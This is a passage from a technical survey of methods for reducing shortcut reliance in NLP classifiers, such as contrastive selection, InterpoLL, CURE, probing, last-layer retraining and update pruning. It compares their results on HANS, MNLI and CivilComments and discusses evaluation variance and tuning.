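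Both selection rules contributed to the gain. Choosing positives at random lowered accuracy on HANS from 68.3% to 65.9%, and choosing negatives at random lowered it to 65.8%. The settings mattered about as much. Raising the probability threshold from 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves fewer positives to choose from, lowered accuracy to 64.9%. Using 500 positives instead of 150 lowered it to 66.1%, perhaps because the larger set includes examples with the same shortcut as the anchor. Lyu and colleagues used the settings that scored best on HANS, so a developer without such a test would probably see a smaller gain.

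Correct-N-Contrast (Michael Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a first model with plain cross-entropy and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut. Two examples are positives for each other if they have the same label but different predictions, and negatives if they have different labels but the same prediction. A first model that relies on overlap predicts entailment for both pair A and pair B, whose labels differ, so A becomes a negative for B. A neutral pair that the first model labels correctly becomes a positive for B.

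This method needs no distance measure, but it assumes that examples with the same prediction share a shortcut. Two contradictions that the first model recognises from different words, "nobody" and "sleeping", have the same label and the same prediction, so the method never treats them as positives for each other. It also can't distinguish errors caused by a shortcut from other errors. A difficult pair that the first model arbitrarily mislabels "entailment" will also serve as a negative for pair B, even if it has no overlap.

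Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, tested Correct-N-Contrast with BERT. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 72.4% on HANS and fell from 84.9% to 83.1% on MNLI. Group DRO did about as well on HANS, at 72.5%. Correct-N-Contrast took 39 hours to train, compared with four for plain fine-tuning and no more than eight for any other method they timed.

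### Mixing representations

InterpoLL, a method from Korakakis and colleagues, also pairs examples that have the same label but differ in the shortcut. It mixes the two examples' vectors instead of comparing them.

1. A small BERT trained with plain cross-entropy divides the training data into "majority" examples, which it gets right, and "minority" examples, which it gets wrong.
2. For each majority example in a batch, the method picks a random minority example with the same label.
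3. It replaces the majority example's vector with (1 − λ) times that vector plus λ times the minority example's vector, where λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5.
4. The classification head predicts the label from the mixed vector, and training updates the whole model in the usual way. Minority examples stay as they are.

Pair A would typically be a majority example, and its partner would be an entailment example with little overlap. Since λ averages 0.25, the vector for pair A keeps about three quarters of its overlap signal and gains features that indicate entailment without overlap. Pair B is a minority example, so its overlap signal stays at full strength. Each minority example also contributes to many mixtures, so the head trains on its features far more often than under plain training.

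Korakakis and colleagues compared InterpoLL with two older mixing methods. Mixup mixes random pairs of examples and their labels. LISA mixes examples with the same label but different groups, or the same group but different labels, so it needs group labels for the training data. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority groups |
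|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
| Mixup | 84.7 | 69.3 | 84.9 | 66.9 |
| LISA | 84.5 | 72.2 | 84.4 | 70.7 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 83.1 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 70.1 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 |

InterpoLL did best on both difficult tests and lost less than a point of in-distribution accuracy. It also raised accuracy on PAWS from 33.8% to 56.9% and on FEVER's challenge set from 55.9% to 68.7%. Training took five hours, one hour more than plain fine-tuning.

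However, mixup accounts for about half of the improvement on HANS, although it does not take shortcuts into account. Mixing vectors seems to help by itself, perhaps because it makes individual examples harder to memorise. Matching majority with minority examples would then explain the other half on HANS and about two thirds of the improvement on CivilComments. Further tests support the matching rule, as results on HANS were worse when the partner had a different label or when the method diluted minority examples with majority ones.

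InterpoLL's results hardly depended on which model found the minority examples. Accuracy on HANS was 75.6% when a tiny BERT found them, 74.8% when BERT-large did, and 75.3% when the main model found them itself after two passes through the data. With product of experts, by contrast, Sanh and colleagues found that a larger weak model could ruin the main one. InterpoLL uses only the list of the weak model's errors, so an overconfident weak model can't distort a combined prediction. A mistakenly listed example also does limited harm, because its vector makes up at most half of a mixture.

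The gains were smaller for larger models. On HANS, eight models with roughly 340 million to 3 billion parameters improved by 4.4 to 6.6 points. The largest, T5-3B, improved from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS and from 51.2% to 65.1% on PAWS. All eight models date from 2020 or earlier.

When Korakakis and colleagues gave 5% of the training examples wrong labels, InterpoLL scored 64.8% on MNLI and plain BERT 41.8%. They present this as evidence that InterpoLL tolerates noise. The result is hard to interpret, though, because plain BERT had scored 84.9% on clean data, and a loss of 43 points is surprisingly large for so few wrong labels. Something else about the set-up may have contributed.

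### Shortcuts in the topic of a text

Masking works on words, but some shortcuts involve broader concepts. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews may associate food in general with positive sentiment, whichever dishes a review mentions. In CURE, Kocak and colleagues try to remove such concepts from the representation.

They first had GPT-4o label each review with a concept and merge similar concepts. They trained on reviews whose concepts were most strongly associated with sentiment and tested on those whose concepts were least associated with it. The method itself has three stages.

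1. A small network, the content extractor, transforms the vector from a frozen language model. It learns to make a concept classifier's predictions as uniform as possible. A second network has to reconstruct the original vector from the result, which keeps the extractor from discarding everything.
2. A debiasing network processes both the original vector and the extracted one. Its loss is max(0, 1 − cos − M), where cos is the similarity between its two outputs and M is a margin. With a margin of zero, the loss disappears only when the two outputs point in the same direction, so that the concept no longer makes a difference.
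3. The debiasing network and the classification head train together on sentiment.

The first stage resembles adversarial training, since it hides information from a second classifier. The second stage is only loosely contrastive, because it has a positive pair but no negatives. The developer can also reverse the loss to strengthen a concept, for example when the classifier will only process data with the same imbalance.

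On the shifted test set of IMDB film reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.5% and its F1 score from 74.9 to 84.5. Accuracy on reviews from the training distribution also rose, from 88.5% to 89.7%. On Yelp, accuracy on the shifted test set rose from 89.3% to 91.5%. All the Yelp accuracies are multiples of a quarter of a percent, which suggests that the test set has only 400 reviews and that the gain amounts to nine of them.

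Without the reconstruction network, RoBERTa's accuracy on the shifted Yelp data fell to 79.8%, well below its accuracy with plain training. Kocak and colleagues suspect that the extractor then maps all reviews to similar vectors, which would make the concept classifier uncertain but also remove the information the sentiment classifier needs. In an ordinary contrastive loss, negatives prevent this by keeping the vectors of different examples apart.

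### When a shortcut solves the contrastive task

A shortcut can also solve the contrastive task, which is the main objection to contrastive methods. The encoder can lower the loss by using any feature that positives share and negatives lack. For example, if the anchor and its positive are both contradictions with "never" in the hypothesis, and none of the negatives contains that word, the encoder can match the anchor to its positive without comparing premise and hypothesis.

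Robinson and colleagues showed that this weakness comes from the loss itself, not only from poor optimisation. They studied images without labels, where the positive is an altered copy of the anchor and the negatives are other images. Their proof assumes that an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that the number of negatives goes to infinity. Under these assumptions, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents or ignores any given feature. The loss is lowest when the encoder gives the anchor and its positive the same vector and spreads the vectors of different images evenly. An encoder can do both using a single feature with enough variety, so it doesn't need to represent the others.

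Their experiments suggest that lowering the contrastive loss can make encoders worse at capturing some features. In one dataset, each image had a color, a shape and a texture, with ten possible values each. Across 33 encoders, those with a lower loss tended to produce vectors that predicted color more accurately but shape and texture less accurately. In another dataset, they pasted copies of a handwritten digit over photos of objects. Encoders with a lower loss were better at identifying the digit but worse at identifying the object.

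Making the comparisons harder, with a lower temperature or more similar negatives, led the encoder to represent shape and texture well and color poorly. A second proof explains this by showing that every encoder that minimises the loss ignores any feature shared by the anchor, the positive and all the negatives.

This second result supports choosing negatives that share the shortcut, because it implies that the encoder must then rely on other features. It also implies that training can remove features that the task requires. If every example compared with pair B had full overlap, training wouldn't lead the encoder to represent overlap, which the task needs. The limit of counterfactual edits has a similar cause, since the features that an editor leaves unchanged can't distinguish the original from the edited text.

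One response is to change the loss. Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which subtracts a constant ε from the similarity to the positive and adds ε to the similarity to each negative. This amounts to moving the vectors in the direction that hides the features the encoder currently uses. Training then minimises the average of the original and modified losses. In the example with a similarity of 0.8 to the positive and 0.2 to the negative, an ε of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.26 to 0.37. Training therefore still pushes the encoder to learn further features after one feature has solved the task. On the images with three features, the method improved the representation of all three at once. On ImageNet100, a set of photos in 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%. Robinson and colleagues did not test it on text.

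Supervised methods for text also have two protections that Robinson and colleagues' analysis doesn't include. First, they keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which rewards the encoder for retaining any feature that helps predict the label. This protects legitimate uses of overlap but also rewards shortcuts. Second, their positives are different texts with the same label instead of altered copies of one text, so the developer can select positives that don't share the shortcut.

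That selection covers only the shortcuts that the developer or the weak model has found. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, a model trained to rely less on some may rely more on the others. It argues that this is mainly a problem of identifying the shortcuts, not of training against them. In contrastive methods, these two problems are hard to separate. An unidentified shortcut that predicts the label will occur in many positive pairs and few negative pairs, so the contrastive loss will reward the model for using it.

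There is some evidence that a weak model can find several shortcuts at once. Lyu and colleagues trained probes to detect from BERT's vectors whether an MNLI example contained a given shortcut. Compared with plain training, their method lowered probe accuracy from 88.8% to 85.4% for word overlap and from 85.4% to 80.3% for negation words, although the weak model had no information about either. But these are the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI, and the experiment had no probes for others, so it can't show what happened to them.

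## What changes inside a model trained against a shortcut, 2021 to 2026

Training a model against a shortcut could change either of its two parts. The encoder might learn features it lacked before, such as who did what to whom, or the classification head might start relying on useful features that the encoder already produced. HANS scores can't distinguish these changes because they depend only on the model's answers. The difference matters in practice because retraining the head alone is quick and needs no special loss.

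### Measuring how easily a shortcut can be extracted

One way to examine an encoder is to freeze it and train a small classifier, called a probe, on its vectors. Probes had already recovered much of the shortcut information from adversarially trained encoders.

A probe's final accuracy is a coarse measure, because with enough training data a probe can score well even when the information is hard to find. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, also accounts for how much data the probe needs. It uses the probe to compress a list of yes-or-no labels, such as whether each pair has full overlap.

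1. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the vectors, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 2% of the labels at a cost of one bit each.
2. Both train the same probe on those labels and apply it to the next block. If the probe gives a correct label the probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.50 and 0.15 bits when p is 0.90.
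3. They retrain the probe on all the labels so far and move on to the next block, until no labels remain.

Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. A higher value means the property is easier to extract.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, applied this measure to BERT models fine-tuned on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with debiased focal loss, product of experts or confidence regularization. The bias-only model was a model built for a known shortcut, a tiny BERT, or a BERT trained on a small sample. They then used linear probes to test for three features: full word overlap, a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise, and any of 27 negation words in the hypothesis or claim. Half of the examples in each probing set had the feature.

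The table gives selected results for overlap on MNLI, averaged over five runs. The last column shows percent accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap part of HANS.

| Training | Bias-only model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretraining only | – | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
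| Product of experts | Tiny BERT | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularization | Small-sample BERT | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | Tiny BERT | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Plain fine-tuning made overlap much easier to extract, and every method meant to counter shortcuts made it even easier. This probe has 18,542 training labels, so a compression of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits and a compression of 4.8 to about 3,900.

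Mendelson and Belinkov also report that models with larger gains on the challenge sets tended to have shortcuts that were easier to extract. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and feature, with values from 0.29 to 0.76 in those six. The exception was negation on MNLI, at −0.26, where the methods made negation slightly easier to extract but barely changed accuracy on hard examples. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none would pass a conventional significance test by itself.

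Better evidence supports the weaker claim that these methods do not remove the shortcut from the encoder. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised the focal loss's γ from 1 to 4, both kinds of overlap became easier to extract from the encoder's vectors. Results from probes for nine general sentence properties, such as tense, changed very little, so the vectors had not become easier to read in every respect. Lyu and colleagues later repeated the shortcut probes and found that extractability increased with every method except their own contrastive one. Their method and InterpoLL act directly on the representation, whereas product of experts and reweighting act only on the predictions or the loss.

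Compression for overlap does not always increase, though. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the same HANS pairs from 48% to 62%, and one version of the focal loss raised it to 56%. With both methods, the compression was slightly lower than with plain training.

### Why the shortcut can become easier to read

Neither product of experts nor reweighting penalises the encoder for representing the shortcut. A probe doesn't show how the head uses a feature. It detects word overlap just as well if the head uses overlap as evidence against entailment.

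This second point may explain the result for γ. A γ of 2 or more can overcorrect, making overlap a sign of non-entailment in the weighted data. Overlap then helps predict the label, so training again encourages the encoder to represent it clearly.

Product of experts can also teach the main model to detect the shortcut. If the bias-only model is overconfident on some examples, the main model can compensate only by recognising those examples. In the artificial tests by Clark and colleagues, a token named a label, and the main model learned to give that label too little probability, which it could do only by reading the token.

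Reversal of the shortcut can't be the full explanation, because the focal-loss models of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues still answered "entailment" too often on HANS. Even without reversal, overlap can help the encoder recognise which pairs need a careful check of word order. Pair B, in which the doctor and the lawyer swap roles, needs this check, while many pairs with little overlap do not. Training that concentrates on pairs like B may teach the encoder to use overlap in this way. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test any of these explanations.

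### Retraining only the head

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examines whether an encoder from plain training already has the features the task needs.

1. Train the whole model with plain cross-entropy.
2. Discard the head and freeze the encoder.
3. From held-out data with group labels, draw a subset with equal numbers from every group. For MNLI, the groups are the three labels with and without a negation word.
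4. Train a new linear head on this subset, with an L1 penalty that lets it drop irrelevant features. Repeat this for ten random subsets and average the heads.

Negation doesn't predict the label in the balanced subset, so using it as a shortcut doesn't help the new head. The smallest MNLI group has 613 held-out examples, so each subset has about 3,700 pairs, less than 2% of the size of the training set.

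*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) then compared the procedure with group DRO in more detail. The table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy in percent from both papers. The last column is the new head's gain over plain training divided by group DRO's gain. The two papers divided CivilComments into different groups, so the CivilComments rows are not comparable.

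| Test | Source | Plain | Plain, new head | Group DRO | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Kirichenko and colleagues | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75% |
| MNLI | Izmailov and colleagues | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 85% |
| CivilComments, 16 groups | Kirichenko and colleagues | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 101% |
| CivilComments, 4 groups | Izmailov and colleagues | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 92% |

Training a new head therefore achieves most of the gain from group DRO, even though group DRO trains the entire model. The new head also lowers average accuracy, which fell in experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues from 82.8% to 82.1% on MNLI and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments.

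Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the heads of their group DRO models. If group DRO had produced a better encoder, a new head should have scored higher on that encoder than on the plain one. On MNLI, a new head scored 73.3% on the group DRO encoder and 72.6% on the plain encoder. On CivilComments, the scores were 77.3% and 78.8%. The new heads also did no better than group DRO's original heads, so the original heads were probably already close to the best possible for their encoders.

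The encoder still matters a great deal, mostly through the choice of model and ordinary fine-tuning. In separate runs on MNLI, a new head on a BERT that had only been pretrained reached 37.4% on the worst group, compared with 73.8% after plain fine-tuning. The figure was 84.8% with DeBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model. Plain fine-tuning also made negation easier to read from BERT's vectors, consistent with the description-length results.

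A new head can't use features that the encoder never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with images that had an easy shortcut (a handwritten 0 or 1) in one half and the object to classify in the other. When the objects were cars and trucks, a new head could not recover the object well if the digit predicted the label perfectly, but it could if the digit was right 99% of the time. For text, both papers tested only negation and mentions of identity groups, so they leave open whether a plain BERT represents word order well enough for a new head to solve pair B.

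### A readable feature need not be a used one

The probing results need not be alarming, because a feature can be in the vector without influencing the answer. If the vectors encode overlap along one direction and the linear head's weights are perpendicular to it, changing a vector along that direction doesn't change the scores. Mendelson and Belinkov note that a more extractable shortcut isn't necessarily bad.

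A probe can also misrepresent what the vectors contain. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe for a concept may use other features that correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If correlated task features help separate those examples, using them widens the margin, so the probe gives them some weight.

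Part of the compression measured for overlap in MNLI may come from features of entailment, because the two are correlated. McCoy and colleagues found that 89% of pairs with full overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of other pairs. A probe given only each pair's label could therefore detect full overlap with about 78% accuracy on a balanced set. But Mendelson and Belinkov saw the same trends when they ran their probes on examples with a single label, so this correlation doesn't account for their main finding.

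The problem is more serious for methods that use a probe to remove a feature. Kumar and colleagues trained a RoBERTa to detect contradictions on data in which the negation feature never varied, so the model could not learn it as a shortcut. They then tried to remove negation by null-space projection, which trains a probe, deletes the part of every vector along the probe's direction, and repeats. Although the model didn't rely on negation, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing whenever negation and the label were correlated in the data used for removal. A drop in accuracy after such a removal is therefore not evidence that the model was using the feature.

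Adversarial training did somewhat better on MNLI, but it only partly removed the reliance on negation. It also made a model that had not relied on negation start to do so.

Kumar and colleagues propose measuring a model's reliance on a shortcut from its answers. Their spuriousness score is |1 − a/a*|, where a is the model's accuracy on examples that conflict with the shortcut and a* is the accuracy on the same examples of a model trained without access to the shortcut. If a is 60% and a* is 80%, the score is 0.25. Computing the score requires labels for the shortcut, and it doesn't show where in the model the reliance occurs.

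### Neighbouring words before and after fine-tuning

Later work has tried to link the representation more closely to the model's decisions. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) tracks how fine-tuning moves individual words in RoBERTa's vector space. It uses Amazon reviews filtered so that "book" mostly occurs in positive reviews and "movie" in negative ones. Before fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards, they included words that really do express a negative opinion, such as "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted".

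One score measures how far the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours shifts during fine-tuning. For "movie", it was 67.4 with biased training data and 0.09 with unbiased data. For "film", which the filtering did not alter, it was 0.03 in both cases. The same effect occurs with natural shortcuts. In the film reviews of SST-2, the neighbours of "Spielberg" changed from similar-looking names to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

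These results challenge the view that plain training produces a good enough encoder. The table gives percentage accuracy on test examples that contain one of the manipulated words. The second dataset is Jigsaw, a collection of online comments in which the word "people" was made to signal toxicity.

| Training | Amazon | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.3 | 50.3 |
| Plain, new head from 5% of the unbiased data | 83.1 | 75.0 |
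| Plain, new head from all of the unbiased data | 88.9 | 78.0 |
| Penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning, with the pretrained weights frozen | 92.9 | 78.2 |
| Plain, entirely on unbiased data | 95.6 | 82.2 |

A new head recovered most of the lost accuracy, as it did on MNLI and CivilComments. But keeping the encoder close to its pretrained state worked better, which suggests that the shortcut had also damaged the encoder. This method also needed no unbiased examples. The cues in this experiment were so strong that plain training left the model close to guessing, so a weaker natural shortcut may do less damage.

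### The angle between the task and the shortcut

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, compares two probes with each other. One predicts the task label and the other predicts the shortcut feature. If their weight vectors are w_c and w_s, the entanglement of a layer is

|cos(w_c, w_s)|,

which is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The idea is that a shortcut does little harm when a model encodes it in a direction unrelated to the task.

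Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data containing three shortcuts. In the first, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The second added "Speaker 1:" to positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. The third was word overlap in MNLI. The shortcut was present, or pointed to the right label, in 99% of the training examples.

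Another version of the training also penalized alignment between the two directions. The table compares this version with Just Train Twice, which repeats the examples a first model gets wrong. The table shows percent accuracy on test data where the shortcut is absent or doesn't predict the label.

| Shortcut | Model | Plain | Alignment penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
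| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| MNLI overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| MNLI overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

Just Train Twice had few training errors to upweight. Llama's first run misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples for capitals, and the two models misclassified 92 and 291 for overlap. The penalty doesn't depend on training errors, so it can act on a model that fits its training data almost perfectly.

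Probes detected the speaker prefix almost perfectly, but its entanglement after plain training was below 0.01, compared with 0.28 and 0.23 for capitals. The models also lost less accuracy with the prefix, and the penalty gave no benefit. This is consistent with the idea that a shortcut can be easy to detect without having much influence.

However, these results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four improvements from the penalty are exactly 10.0 points, an unlikely coincidence for separate training runs, and the main results come from a single random seed. Entanglement also doesn't separate harmful from harmless shortcuts as neatly as the table suggests. In smaller experiments that tracked entanglement during training, its values were in much the same range for word overlap and the speaker prefix. Llama's accuracy in those experiments was also 30 points lower without the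 speaker prefix than with it.

### Cutting away part of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii edited the weights instead of the vectors. They subtracted each pretrained weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and broke the difference down using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components ordered by size. They then added only the largest components back to the pretrained weights. This requires no group labels or further training.

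They tested three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, MNLI, FEVER and Quora Question Pairs. Deleting components reduced the accuracy gap between groups in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They report a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in their detailed results is 68%, or about threefold. The smallest is 23%, on MNLI.

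Keeping the smallest components or a random selection, instead of the largest, lowered accuracy more for the same reduction in the gap. LoRA, which restricts the update to a few components from the start of training, reduced the gap less at the same accuracy. Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

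The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20% of the update's components, although about three quarters of them are needed to account for 90% of its size (measured by squared singular values). Removing so many moves the model a good way back towards its pretrained state, which had not yet learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii accept that this simpler explanation may account for some of the reduction, and they did not probe the deleted components to find out what they encode.

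A control experiment helps to show what happens when deleting components merely returns a model to its pretrained state. Researchers added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, so that fine-tuning taught the model to rely on the marker. As they deleted components, the gap closed and accuracy rose at the same pace, from 51% towards the pretrained model's 88%. On CivilComments, the gap shrank while the smallest model's accuracy stayed at about 81%, which makes some selective removal of the shortcut plausible there.

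### Better features or better use of them

The evidence suggests that group DRO helps mainly by making better use of features the encoder already has. A new head on a plain encoder achieves nearly the same worst-group accuracy, and group DRO's own encoder offers no clear advantage. The Amazon experiment limits this conclusion, because a very strong shortcut can distort the encoder so much that a new head no longer fully corrects the problem.

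It is less certain whether product of experts and the focal loss teach an encoder better features for the task. They do change the encoder, but usually in a way that makes the shortcut easier to read from it. One could test for better features by training new heads on these encoders and on a plain one, using the same balanced data, and comparing the results on HANS, but none of these studies did so.

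A developer can't judge a model's robustness from a probe. The model may encode a shortcut clearly but hardly use it, as with the speaker prefix in Gemma, or the probe may miss a shortcut that the head still uses. A developer can tell whether the model relies on a shortcut only from its predictions on examples where the shortcut fails.

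## Whether the gains hold beyond the targeted test, 2020 to 2025

Most of the evidence for these methods is a higher score on a challenge set, usually HANS. But a HANS score can also rise because of a lucky training run, or because the developer picked the settings that did best on HANS. Even when the gain is real, the model may rely more on another shortcut, and a better pretrained model might have given the same gain with less work.

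### Chance and tuning

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* to see how much the results depend on chance. All runs started from the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI's development set ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs of HANS, in percent.

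| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Lexical overlap, passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

The second row contains pairs like pair B, in which the doctor and the lawyer swap roles. Some runs got two thirds of these right and others got none. The range in the first row includes both earlier measurements for plain BERT, 16% and 49%.

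The runs seem to end in two kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by their position in the loss landscape. Models in the same group can be connected by a path of weights along which the loss stays low. The groups almost exactly matched the split between models that did relatively well on the lexical overlap pairs and models that failed.

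Clark and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 3.5 points between runs for the overall HANS score. With that much variation, two five-run averages have to differ by about 4.4 points, and two single runs by about 10, for the difference to exceed two standard errors. Most methods improve on plain training by 5 to 10 points, so their averaged gains are probably real, but the differences between methods are mostly too small to rank them.

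Gains on the subsequence and constituent pairs are the most reliable, because scores from plain runs vary so little there. The product-of-experts gains that He and colleagues reported on these pairs are far larger than chance could explain.

A small test set also adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase dataset. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation for an unlimited test set was only 0.21 points. This noise matters little for HANS, which has 5,000 pairs in each of its main categories, but more for PAWS, where most papers use 677 pairs.

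Tuning is harder to correct for. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues all chose at least one setting by its score on the same challenge set they reported results on. The best measurement of how much such choices affect scores is for worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven training methods on MNLI, CivilComments and two image datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, with five runs each.

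With settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, plain training averaged 73.5% on the worst group and group DRO averaged 80.5%. With settings chosen by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, the figures fell to 57.9% and 65.6%. Plain training that used group labels only to choose settings therefore beat group DRO that used them only in training, 73.5% to 65.6%.

The retuning also removed one published gain. Just Train Twice had originally gained almost five points on MNLI's worst group, but in the new comparison it scored 67.5% and plain training scored 67.6%.

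Tuning on a challenge set can be defended because in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that BERT's accuracy on MNLI levels off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS keeps rising until about the tenth. A developer who ends training when MNLI accuracy levels off will therefore stop too early. It would be safer to choose settings on one challenge set and report results on another than to use the same set for both.

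### Shortcuts that the training did not target

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on MNLI not to rely on three shortcuts and tested every model on seven challenge sets. The three bias-only models used word overlap, the hypothesis alone, and the lengths of the two sentences, respectively. The table shows selected results in percent, each the median of three runs. The "misleading phrases" are phrases in MNLI hypotheses that point to a wrong label. The column for other datasets averages four general inference tests.

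| Training | SNLI-hard | Misleading phrases | HANS | Other datasets | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Product, word overlap | 71.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Product, hypothesis only | 71.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Product, sentence length | 72.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
| Product, all three | 71.3 | 70.4 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Three reweighted models combined | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

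Training against word overlap raised the HANS score by 7 points but lowered accuracy on misleading phrases by almost 4. The product of experts with a hypothesis-only model did not help even on the two tests for hypothesis cues. With so few runs, many of these differences could be due to chance. However, training against sentence length lowered the HANS score with reweighting as well, to 56.9%.

Putting all three bias-only models into one product gave a lower HANS score than plain training. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had combined overlap and hypothesis cues successfully, so the length model may be the cause. Training a separate reweighted model against each shortcut and combining the three models' predictions worked better. This requires running three models at test time, and some of the gain may come from combining models, since there was no ensemble of three plain BERTs for comparison.

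Real datasets contain an unknown number of shortcuts, so it is hard to tell what a model relies on after it stops using one of them. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six artificial tasks with exactly two shortcuts each, three using sequences of numbers and three using sentences. In the number tasks, the first shortcut is a symbol that occurs with one label, and the second is a number that appears at the same position in both sequences. The researchers trained BERT not to rely on the first shortcut but did not target the second.

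The table shows how often the model's prediction matched the label associated with the untargeted shortcut. A value of 50% means the shortcut has no influence. The last two columns give accuracy on test data without either shortcut.

| Task | Plain | Reweighting | Product | Confidence regularization | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which first number is larger | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
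| Which sum is larger | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Divisibility of sums | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonym or antonym | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| What a pronoun refers to | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Reweighting and product of experts almost eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut, so a challenge set for that shortcut would have shown a large improvement. But both methods increased reliance on the other shortcut in all six tasks, and confidence regularization did so in three of them.

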